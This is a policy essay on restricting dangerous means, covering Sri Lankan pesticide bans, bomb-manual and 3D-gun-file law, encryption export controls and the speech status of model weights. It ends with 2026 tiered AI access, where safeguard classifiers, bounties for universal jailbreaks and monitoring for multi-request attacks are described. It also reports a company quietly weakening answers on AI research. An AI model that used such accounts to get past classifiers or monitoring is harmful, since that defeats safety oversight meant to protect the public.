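In 2007, David Gunnell and colleagues made the first careful assessment of these bans. They found 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years, according to a statement from the University of Bristol. The timing of the decline matched regulation better than it matched unemployment, divorce, civil war or total pesticide use. But improvements in medical care and transport to hospital also contributed, and *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975-2012* shows that rates among people aged 17 to 25 had been falling since the early 1980s, well before the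 main bans.

A widely repeated estimate is that Sri Lanka saved 93,000 lives over 20 years. Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, say this happened "predominantly through regulation of pesticides". If the suicide rate had stayed at 47 until 2015 instead of falling steadily to 24 and then 14, about 80,000 more people would have died, and more still if much of the fall came early. So 93,000 is close to the number of deaths avoided by the entire fall from the peak. The bans probably didn't cause all of that fall, though the rate had been climbing until 1995 and might have gone higher without them.

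### The last round of bans

Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) examined the bans of 2008–2011 separately in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*. They used police records of suicides to calculate the trend for 2001–2010, extended it to 2015 and compared this projection with what happened.

Pesticide suicides in 2015 were about half the number expected from the trend, a difference of 937 deaths (uncertainty range 574 to 1,389). Total suicides were 495 lower than expected (range 191 to 828).

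The gap between those two figures seems to be mostly displacement to other methods. Suicides by other methods were 394 above the trend according to the paper's table (its text gives 645). Knipe and colleagues call the rise relatively modest. That seems generous, since even the lower figure is about 40% of the pesticide deaths avoided, though most of the reduction in deaths remained.

Falling unemployment and better health care could also have reduced suicides in those years, but neither changed suddenly when pesticide deaths did. Total pesticide use dipped and then partly recovered, while deaths kept falling.

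*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) followed 79,780 people admitted to ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019 after deliberately poisoning themselves. The share of pesticide patients who died fell from 10.9% before the 2008–2011 bans to 3.9% afterwards. Pesticides also made up a smaller share of all poisonings after the bans, while medicines, which are much less likely to kill, made up a larger share.

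Sri Lanka then restricted four much less toxic pesticides, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The share of pesticide patients who died then rose to 4.9%. Noghrehchi and colleagues suspect that some people had ended up with more dangerous products. This result is less secure than the first because the study had no control group and fewer hospitals took part in the later years. But it suggests that banning a product from a safer tier can push people to a more dangerous one.

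### The check on harvests

Farmers' main objection to pesticide bans is that crops will suffer. Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008) found no drop in output after the bans of 1995 and 1998 (*Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning*). Rice yields also rose over the period that Knipe and colleagues studied.

In 2021 Sri Lanka's government abruptly stopped imports of all synthetic fertilizers and pesticides. Rice harvests fell sharply, farmers protested, and the government reversed most of the policy within about seven months. The lack of fertilizer probably did more damage than the lack of pesticides, so this was not a clean test of banning all pesticides. But the country's earlier bans on specific pesticides had lasted for decades, partly because farmers could buy effective alternatives.

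### Bangladesh and South Korea

Bangladesh banned all Class I pesticides from farming in 2000. Chowdhury, Dewan and colleagues (2017) found in *Bans of WHO Class I Pesticides in Bangladesh* that the pesticide suicide rate fell from 6.3 per 100,000 in 1996 to 2.2 in 2014, while the rate of suicide by hanging rose from 3.5 to 4.2. They estimated that there were 35,071 fewer pesticide suicides in 2001–2014 than expected from the earlier trend. A comparison with neighbouring countries showed no sign that the bans harmed rice production.

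The estimate is less reliable than it looks because it extends a five-year trend over the next fourteen years. The same method also predicted 76,642 more "unnatural" deaths than the police recorded, but that category includes road crashes, drownings and snake bites. Around 40,000 of the deaths in that gap had nothing to do with pesticides, so either something else was also making Bangladesh safer or the police were recording a smaller share of deaths.

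The hospital data are more convincing. People came to hospital with pesticide poisoning about as often as before, but the share who died fell from 15.1% to 9.5%. Better treatment may have contributed to the fall, since the earlier figure covers three decades.

South Korea stopped renewing paraquat's registration in November 2011 and banned it completely in October 2012. It removed several toxic insecticides at about the same time. The government acted mainly because of European decisions and fears about Parkinson's disease, not because of suicides. This makes the ban's effect on suicides a little easier to judge, because after an unusually bad year the number may fall even without a ban.

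Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality*, used national death records from 2004 to 2023. Pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month before the ban to 81 afterwards. They were already falling as young people left farming and the rural population shrank, so the researchers attribute a smaller reduction to the ban, of 48%, or 10,846 deaths avoided. The uncertainty range, from 567 extra deaths to 29,715 fewer, just includes zero. Fitting the trend only to the years before the ban gave an estimate of 11,473 deaths avoided, with a range entirely above zero.

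Total suicides are harder to interpret. South Korea averaged 1,120 a month before the ban and 1,121 after it. Taken alone, these averages would suggest that everyone had switched methods.

Kim and colleagues argue against this. Much of the rise in other methods came from gas poisoning, which jumped in August 2008, more than three years before the ban. The two methods also involved different age groups, with adults of 65 and over accounting for 55% of pesticide suicides but only 7% of gas suicides. The trend in total suicides also turned downwards after the ban, which a comparison of averages does not show.

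This is a good reason to doubt that many people switched to gas. It is a weaker reason to doubt a switch to the other methods, which also became somewhat more common and which older people do use. The study's phrase "no evidence of method substitution" is therefore too strong, though large-scale substitution looks unlikely.

Results elsewhere vary in the same way. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine newer studies from Asia, and pesticide suicides fell in all nine. Only five of the studies measured total suicides, which fell in four. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell by 48% after a regional ban, but total suicides rose by 3%. The reviewers rated only one of the nine studies as at low risk of bias throughout. The evidence that bans reduce pesticide deaths is strong, and the evidence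 that they reduce total suicides is good but less consistent.

### Locked boxes and trained shopkeepers

A government can try to control who can access a product instead of banning it. The pesticide industry and the World Health Organization promoted lockable storage boxes, and farmers in small trials liked them.

*Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of lockable pesticide storage boxes in 180 villages in Sri Lanka with about 224,000 people. A computer randomly chose half of the villages to receive the boxes, and researchers handed out 20,457. They then counted pesticide poisonings for three years through hospitals, police and coroners. The staff who recorded the cases did not know which villages had boxes.

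| | Villages with boxes | Other villages |
|---|---|---|
| Households locking pesticides away after three years | 53% | 5% |
| Pesticide self-poisonings, aged 14 and over | 611 | 641 |
| Deaths from self-harm by any method | 82 | 67 |

After adjustment, the poisoning rate was 7% lower in the villages with boxes, a difference that chance could easily produce. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to an 8% increase. Chance could also explain the difference in deaths. A small benefit is still possible, but a one-third reduction, which the trial was designed to detect, is very unlikely.

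The boxes only worked if a family kept locking them and hiding the key from relatives in the same house, whereas an import ban requires no effort from households. Neglect may not fully explain the results, though, because the boxes did no better in the first year than in the third.

Some governments have also kept the weedkiller paraquat legal but required a prescription, a signature or a professional applicator. *Paraquat at 63*, a 2025 review of paraquat rules, reports that these countries often went on to ban it because deaths had not fallen. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a 2025 overview of earlier reviews, cites a 15-country review that found bans more effective than licensing.

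This is relevant to the choice European governments made between banning and licensing explosives precursors, but doesn't settle it. A licensing officer asks whether the buyer has a legitimate use. Someone at risk of suicide in a farming village usually has one, or lives with someone who does. A would-be bomber is more likely to have to invent one, so checking buyers is more likely to work for explosives.

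Pesticide sellers might notice some customers at risk of poisoning themselves. In Sri Lanka, people who were drunk or did not farm made up 72% of the high-risk customers that researchers had identified. *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* reports a pilot in which 28 sellers had two hours of training in recognising such customers. Three months later, the sellers' knowledge and attitudes had improved. These results don't show whether fewer people were poisoned. A much larger trial, in an area with about 2.7 million people, is meant to test that.

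The results of a recent Indian trial are more encouraging for softer measures. *Implementation of an integrated community based suicide prevention programme* (2025) tested a combination of pesticide lockers, mental health work with young people and training for health workers in 116 villages in Gujarat. Suicide deaths fell, but attempts did not fall significantly. The three measures were introduced together, so the lockers may have contributed a lot or nothing. Eddleston and Weerasinghe (2026), who had worked on the Sri Lankan box trial, questioned the pesticide part of the result in *The results of the SPIRIT trial’s pesticide intervention need more critical analysis*.

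### Why most of the deaths did not move elsewhere

When one method of suicide is restricted, some people turn to another, as the Sri Lankan figures suggest, but not everyone does. *Pattern of pesticide storage before pesticide self-poisoning in rural Sri Lanka* (Mohamed, Manuweera and colleagues, 2009) describes pesticide self-poisoning in rural Asia as "mostly impulsive". A crisis may pass within hours, so what is in the house at the time matters a great deal. Rubbo and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of people who harm themselves later die by suicide, so surviving usually does more than postpone a suicide.

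Pesticides also differ in how often they kill. *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Buckley, Fahim and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who died ranged from zero for several pesticides to about 42% for the deadliest. Banning the deadliest pesticides can therefore save lives even if just as many people poison themselves.

A simple formula combines the two effects. Let f₁ be the share of people who die after using the restricted product, f₂ the share who die after using the substitute, and s the share of people who turn to a substitute at all. Then

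share of deaths prevented = 1 − s × (f₂ ÷ f₁)

In the Sri Lankan hospitals, the death rate for pesticides fell from 10.9% to 3.9%. With these values for f₁ and f₂, the restriction would still prevent 64% of the deaths if everyone switched (s = 1), and 82% if only half did. But if the substitute is deadlier than the original and everyone switches, the result is negative, meaning the restriction increases deaths.

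Britain had a similar experience with domestic gas, which almost every household used. Gas made from coal contained carbon monoxide, and in the early 1960s it accounted for over 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry moved to cheaper and much less toxic supplies, ending with natural gas from the North Sea. Total suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most of Europe. People could still cook with gas and did not have to pass a check to use it. The Australian gun studies also found no rise in other methods as gun suicides fell.

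### Attackers who plan

Both parts of the formula are different for a terrorist group than for a person in a sudden crisis. The group has months to find a substitute, so s may be close to 1, and it chooses the substitute based on how much damage it will do.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler tested whether making one kind of terrorist attack harder leads to more of other kinds. Their statistical model tracked several kinds of attack together, using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. After American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, mostly with metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger protection for American embassies led to fewer attacks on the buildings but more assassinations.

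The study had no comparison group, and terrorism was changing for many other reasons in the 1970s, but it does suggest that organised attackers adapt. That doesn't settle whether the detectors saved lives overall, because a kidnapping endangers fewer people than an airliner hijacking, while an assassin intends to kill.

Many hijackers in that period were not terrorists. They wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and kidnapping or assassination was no substitute. The detectors seem to have stopped these hijackers, while redirecting terrorists to other kinds of attack. William Landes, another economist, estimated in 1978 that without screening there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings of American aircraft in the following four years. Some of that reduction may be due to a February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to prosecute or return hijackers, which also helped.

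### A drug market that recovered

Illegal drug makers persist for a different reason: their customers keep paying. In May 1995, American authorities shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the consequences, mostly in California.

| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
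|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

This unusually large disruption of a drug supply worked for a while, but other suppliers then replaced the two companies. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in violent or property crime even while the drug was scarce.

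States later restricted shop sales of cold medicines that contain a methamphetamine precursor. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg found in 2014 that these rules cut the number of small American laboratories by about 36%, with no detectable change in the drug's price, purity or use. Large producers in Mexico supplied the market instead, and they switched to a different starting chemical when Mexico tightened its own rules. Having fewer home laboratories meant fewer fires and poisoned houses, which was a benefit but not the main aim of the rules.

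### When restriction works

What matters most is how much deadlier the restricted product is than the next-best option. If it is much deadlier, restricting it saves lives even if everybody switches, but if the difference is small, the benefit depends on people giving up the attempt. For an AI model, the comparison is between the help it would give an attacker and the help available from other models, books and people. Even a very capable model can be barely worth restricting if something almost as good is free to download.

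Restrictions also work better against less persistent people. Most would-be mass killers are probably more persistent than a person in a passing crisis but less persistent than a drug cartel. Some lose interest or make mistakes when a plan gets harder, while others keep looking for a way around the restrictions, as the IRA's bomb-makers did.

A restriction is easier to enforce when there are few suppliers and new ones can't easily take their place. Sri Lanka is an island, and a single registrar approves its pesticide imports. Chowdhury and colleagues think the effect of the bans was less clear-cut in Bangladesh because pesticides could cross its many land borders. The methamphetamine market also had few precursor suppliers in 1995, but high profits soon attracted others.

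Pesticide regulators also had the advantage of a constant supply of evidence. Hospitals recorded what each patient had taken and whether they survived, and the records showed that three products accounted for 75% of fatal pesticide poisonings. The registrar could ban those three and then watch what people used next. The Daily Mirror (2026), a Colombo newspaper, reported that Sri Lanka's health minister urged other countries in May 2026 to follow this example. Officials who set limits on bomb ingredients or AI models can't learn this way, because they have to choose what to restrict before there are enough deaths to count.

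## Controlling instructions and digital files

Sri Lanka's registrar could stop a pesticide at the port, but instructions for making a bomb can cross a border in a letter or an email, and the sender still has them. Free societies have mostly regulated the dangerous object, the violent act and the intent behind it, and have rarely withdrawn information once it was public. They have done more to control computer files that do part of the work for the user, such as designs that a 3D printer can turn into a gun. Model weights are more like those files than like a bomb manual.

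### Bomb manuals and the American law of 1999

In 1885 Johann Most, a German anarchist living in New York, published a handbook on explosives and poisons called *The Science of Revolutionary Warfare*. Prosecutors used it as evidence against the defendants at the Haymarket trial the next year. Johann Most went to prison more than once for speeches and articles that urged violence, but not for the handbook.

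Later manuals drew on largely public information. William Powell wrote *The Anarchist Cookbook* (1971) at 19, working mainly in New York's public library and relying on US Special Forces manuals, according to Powerbase's *The Anarchist Cookbook*. In 2013 Powell called for the book to go out of print, but the publisher held the copyright and kept selling it.

Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law against teaching bomb-making for criminal purposes, and the Senate approved it that June. Senator Orrin Hatch had pointed out that explosives companies legitimately teach people to make and use their products, and legal commentators doubted the proposal was constitutional. House and Senate negotiators dropped it in 1996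 and ordered the Justice Department to study the problem.

The department reported in April 1997 that anyone could easily find detailed instructions in reference books and underground publications and on the internet. It had circumstantial evidence that some criminals had used them. But it thought a general ban would conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. The government can rarely punish people for publishing truthful information that they obtained lawfully, even if it is dangerous. It has much more freedom to punish speech that is part of a crime, such as explaining a safe's lock to a burglar. The department therefore supported a narrower version of Feinstein's proposal.

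Congress passed that version in 1999. It created two offences, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. One is distributing bomb-making information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. The other is giving it to someone knowing that they intend to use it for such a crime.

Someone who posts a manual publicly doesn't know what any particular reader is planning, so prosecutors must prove that the person wanted readers to commit violence. A chemistry teacher, mining instructor or publisher who only suspects that some students or readers are dangerous commits no crime.

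The requirement of intent or knowledge comes partly from *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision. Under *Brandenburg*, a state can punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Posting a manual on a website will seldom meet that test. The Congressional Research Service explains that lower courts have treated instruction for a specific crime differently. They rejected free-speech defences from people who coached clients in tax fraud and people who taught a group to build bombs for an expected riot.

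Focusing on intent is also practical, because miners, farmers, police officers and bombers can all use the same facts, and a ban based on content would affect all of them. But the law does little about a bomber who works alone from public sources. It works better against people who help others directly. In 2020 Jarrett Smith, a soldier in Kansas, received 30 months in prison after giving bomb-making information to an undercover FBI agent who had talked of attacking a politician.

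The law would apply awkwardly to AI. A developer that publishes model weights may expect someone to misuse them, but normally doesn't intend this or know who will do it, so neither offence fits. If a user of a hosted model types out a plan for an attack and no employee reads the conversation, it is unclear whether the company "knows" about the plan.

In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland after consulting *Hit Man*, a murder manual from the American publisher Paladin Press. The victims' families sued, and an appeals court ruled in 1997 that the First Amendment did not block the lawsuit. Paladin had conceded, for that stage of the case only, that it intended criminals to use the book. It settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book, but the text is still online.

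European law restricts instructions more tightly. In Britain, people who possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be imprisoned for up to 15 years unless they have a reasonable excuse. Since 2022, online platforms in the EU have generally had one hour after an official order to remove terrorist content, including bomb-making instructions meant for terrorism. Both laws make exceptions for legitimate purposes such as journalism and research. Removal orders probably reduce casual access, but they can't remove copies that people have already saved.

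### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, opposed nuclear weapons and had compiled the information from public sources. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it.

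Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction later that month. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry. But he thought the article might help another country get the bomb sooner, and feared that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* describes the injunction as one of the few in American history to stop a publication of this kind.

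The magazine asked Warren to reconsider because the article's three key concepts were already public. In June, he rejected the argument that "the secret is out" and left the injunction in place (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, United States District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, 1979). In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that covered much of the same material. The government dropped the case the next day. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the order had kept the magazine from publishing the article for six months and nineteen days. The article appeared in the November issue.

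The injunction therefore controlled one publisher but not the information. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of Morland's article. The most likely reason is that a bomb also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a great deal of engineering. So the case is reassuring about information that is useless without rare materials, but much less reassuring about a hacking tool, which needs only a computer. The case also left the law unsettled, because no higher court ruled on the injunction.

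### Printable guns and gun kits

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told Wilson's organisation, Defense Distributed, to take them down because posting them might count as exporting arms without a licence. Wilson complied, but other websites already had copies.

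Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The government fought the case for three years, then agreed in a 2018 settlement to allow publication. A group of states sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the permission to post the files online. The day after the judge extended that order in August, Wilson announced that the company would sell the files to American customers and send them by post or other private means.

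In 2020 the government moved most gun exports to the Commerce Department's rules. These rules don't normally restrict published information, but they require a licence to post a file online if it is ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun or its main component. A machine can follow such a file without the user understanding the design. Publishing the same design in a book doesn't require a licence.

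New Jersey went further in 2018 and made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged that law too. Rules like these can keep the files off mainstream websites, but copies made before the rules still circulate.

Federal regulators have also restricted the sale of gun kits, which contain nearly finished parts for the buyer to complete and assemble. Guns built from these kits often had no serial number, and sellers had not checked the buyers. Police sent the ATF about 1,600 untraceable home-made guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the agency ruled that some kits counted as firearms, so their sellers needed licences and had to put serial numbers on the kits and run background checks on buyers.

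The Supreme Court upheld that rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that at least some kits fit the 1968 law's definition of a firearm, which includes a weapon that someone can readily convert to fire. The decision did not settle the status of every kit or address digital files, and a person who prints the main component at home doesn't have to buy anything the ruling covers. The rule could still prevent many sales to prohibited buyers, because assembling a nearly finished kit is much easier for most people than printing a reliable gun.

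### Encryption becomes an ordinary export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but never brought charges.

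The rules produced two tiers of ordinary software. Netscape, an early web browser, had a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for most foreigners. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days using idle time on institutional computers. At that rate a 56-bit key would have taken over a thousand years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

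Publishers could also get around the controls by printing programs on paper. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but not of a disk containing the same programs. PGP's supporters later printed its source code in books, and volunteers in Europe then scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

In January 2000 the US government let companies export most retail encryption products after a one-time review, and let people post source code online if they notified the authorities. Online shopping needed strong encryption, American companies were losing sales, and researchers had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries by 1999. These commercial pressures probably did more than lawsuits to bring about the change. The White House announced it in September 1999, while still contesting the main court ruling against the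 government.

The weak tier of export-grade keys remained a security problem long after it had lost its purpose. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported these keys, which allowed attackers to trick some up-to-date browsers into using them.

The precedent for AI is limited. Strong encryption mainly protects its users, and criminals who encrypt their messages still have to commit their crimes by other means. A model that can find and exploit software flaws protects people too, but it can also carry out much of an attack itself.

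### Are model weights speech?

EFF brought the main lawsuit against the encryption controls on behalf of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. EFF says the challenge helped establish that "code is speech", and it now uses that principle to oppose export controls on language models.

Courts have treated code as speech without ruling out all limits on it. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then changed its rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001 a third court agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Because the order targeted what the program did on a computer, the court did not apply the strictest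 First Amendment test.

That test, called strict scrutiny, requires the government to show a compelling interest and to restrict no more speech than necessary. An essay on the legal website Lawfare argues that the test should apply to language models because they are models of human expression and therefore "pure speech". *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) defends AI outputs on the grounds that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails.

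Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, disagrees about the weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), he explains that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. Another law professor, Peter Salib, argues that even a model's answers are not protected speech, because they express neither the user's thoughts nor the developer's. On this view, a model would still get some protection as a tool that helps people speak or listen, like a loudspeaker. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly accepts that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

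Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for most downloads, since people want the weights to run the model, not to read them. It fits less well when researchers publish weights for others to study. But the law's scope may matter more than this classification. Preventing mass killing is a compelling interest, so a rule limited to models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in tests might survive even strict scrutiny. A rule covering every large model would be much harder to defend. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

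Export law currently favours publication. The Biden administration briefly put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule, according to Lawfare. The Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the general export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and links this exemption to First Amendment values. Regulators have narrowed the exemption for files used to print guns, and they could try the same for the weights of models with a defined capability to cause mass harm.

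In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because if a court later decided that weights were speech, it would have less reason to strike the system down.

The Supreme Court described protections of this kind in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a cinema manager who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The censor must quickly approve the film or go to court and prove that the law does not protect it, and the court must decide promptly. Licensing rules for speech generally need clear standards too, so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike. The administration's current framework for AI models would have trouble meeting that requirement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open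 Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that the government had not released its text.

These safeguards could conflict with the purpose of an AI licence. A film censor who misses a deadline lets an objectionable film reach a cinema, but if an AI regulator can't prove in time that a model is dangerous, the developer may publish weights that nobody can recall. Giving the regulator longer would reduce that risk, but would also make the licence look more like the open-ended censorship the safeguards are meant to prevent.

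An even harder problem is that a licence would bind only publishers within reach of American law. In June 2026, the day after the US government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's hosted models, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, as Lawfare reports. Licensing American developers would not have stopped that release. Banning Americans from downloading foreign models would raise a separate constitutional question, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that the post office could not withhold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

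Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. For example, American rules could apply to companies that rent out computers to run a dangerous foreign model. This would make misuse harder for people without their own hardware, but it would not affect someone who already had a copy and the machines to run it.

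## Access tiers for AI models in 2026

The strongest American AI models are hosted, so their developers can decide whether to allow each request, whereas a gun dealer checks a customer only once, before the sale. Anthropic and OpenAI can help a user write a program and, a minute later, refuse to help the same user hack one. In 2026 both companies used this control to sell powerful models to the public while reserving the most dangerous abilities for vetted users.

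### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It instead provided the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical software. About 150 organisations got access, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Anthropic hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

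On 9 June the company released one underlying model as two products. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards, and the Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards.

Fable's safeguards are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, an older, weaker model answers it and the user gets a notice. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

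Approval covers one field at a time, much as an Australian gun licence covers only certain categories of gun. Anthropic planned to give approved biologists a version of its model that lacked the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones.

To test the classifiers, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could get past them. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks preventing every such method is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough for its staff to notice. The line between Fable and Mythos therefore depends on continuous monitoring.

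The division has stayed in place through two later versions, although the public tier has widened.

| Month in 2026 | What the public can use | What vetted users can use |
|---|---|---|
| April | Older models only | Mythos Preview |
| June | Fable 5, with nearly all biology and much cybersecurity work rerouted | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners |
| September | Fable 5.1, which can look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them | Mythos 5.1, at first for US organisations only |
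| November | Fable 5.2, still with cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Mythos 5.2, through two expanded application schemes |

### Who qualifies and what the company records

Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the intended users as vetted individuals and organisations whose work the ordinary safeguards affect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply.

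These announcements explain who may apply in much more detail than how Anthropic checks applicants. That matters because GAO got a radioactive materials licence for an invented company, and Breivik set up a real farming business as cover. An AI company has one advantage over a fertilizer dealer, since it can watch what an approved customer does and end the access.

To make that possible, Anthropic began keeping all requests to these models, and the answers, for 30 days, including those from business customers whose data it had not previously kept. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. The records help staff spot attacks spread over many requests, each of which looks harmless by itself.

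Business customers disliked the retention rule, and in September Anthropic announced a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer carries out any human review. A bank with confidential files may need this arrangement, though it also means the bank investigates its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, eligible customers can use Fable with no retained data until the system is ready.

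### What ordinary users lose

The safeguards make little difference to most people doing most kinds of work. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the gap between their test scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On one set of coding tasks in September, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a set of scientific research tasks in November, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a difference that is probably noise.

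The loss falls heavily on a few professions. Although the average is under 5% of sessions, a virologist could be turned away nearly every time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and users who asked about symptoms or laboratory results also got the weaker model. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and the company chose to release the model to everyone else in the meantime.

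On 7 August Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in tests, the new classifier sent biology requests to the weaker model about 85% less often. By Anthropic's revised standard, then, most of the biology requests it had been rerouting were harmless enough for Fable to answer.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development. These requests are hard to classify because good and bad projects can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier has no information about the laboratory behind a request, but vetting can at least establish who works there.

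Fable 5 also limited help with developing advanced AI models. This restriction was harder to defend, because Anthropic competes with some of the people whose work it was limiting and at first did not tell users about the limit. Users cannot appeal against a restriction they don't know about, and an AI researcher might mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it made the limit visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff".

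### OpenAI's limits on Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. The company said Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During testing the model found two such flaws and combined them. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers.

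OpenAI already ran Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that uses identity checks and is open to individuals. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, an account of applying to Anthropic's cyber programme, the blogger Liu mentions having enrolled in OpenAI's and calls the two similar.

Ordinary Astra users face different interruptions from Fable users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate activity and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the flagged action. If a business has connected its own software to the model, the flagged task stops. For someone running a long job overnight, a stopped task is probably worse than getting some answers from a weaker model.

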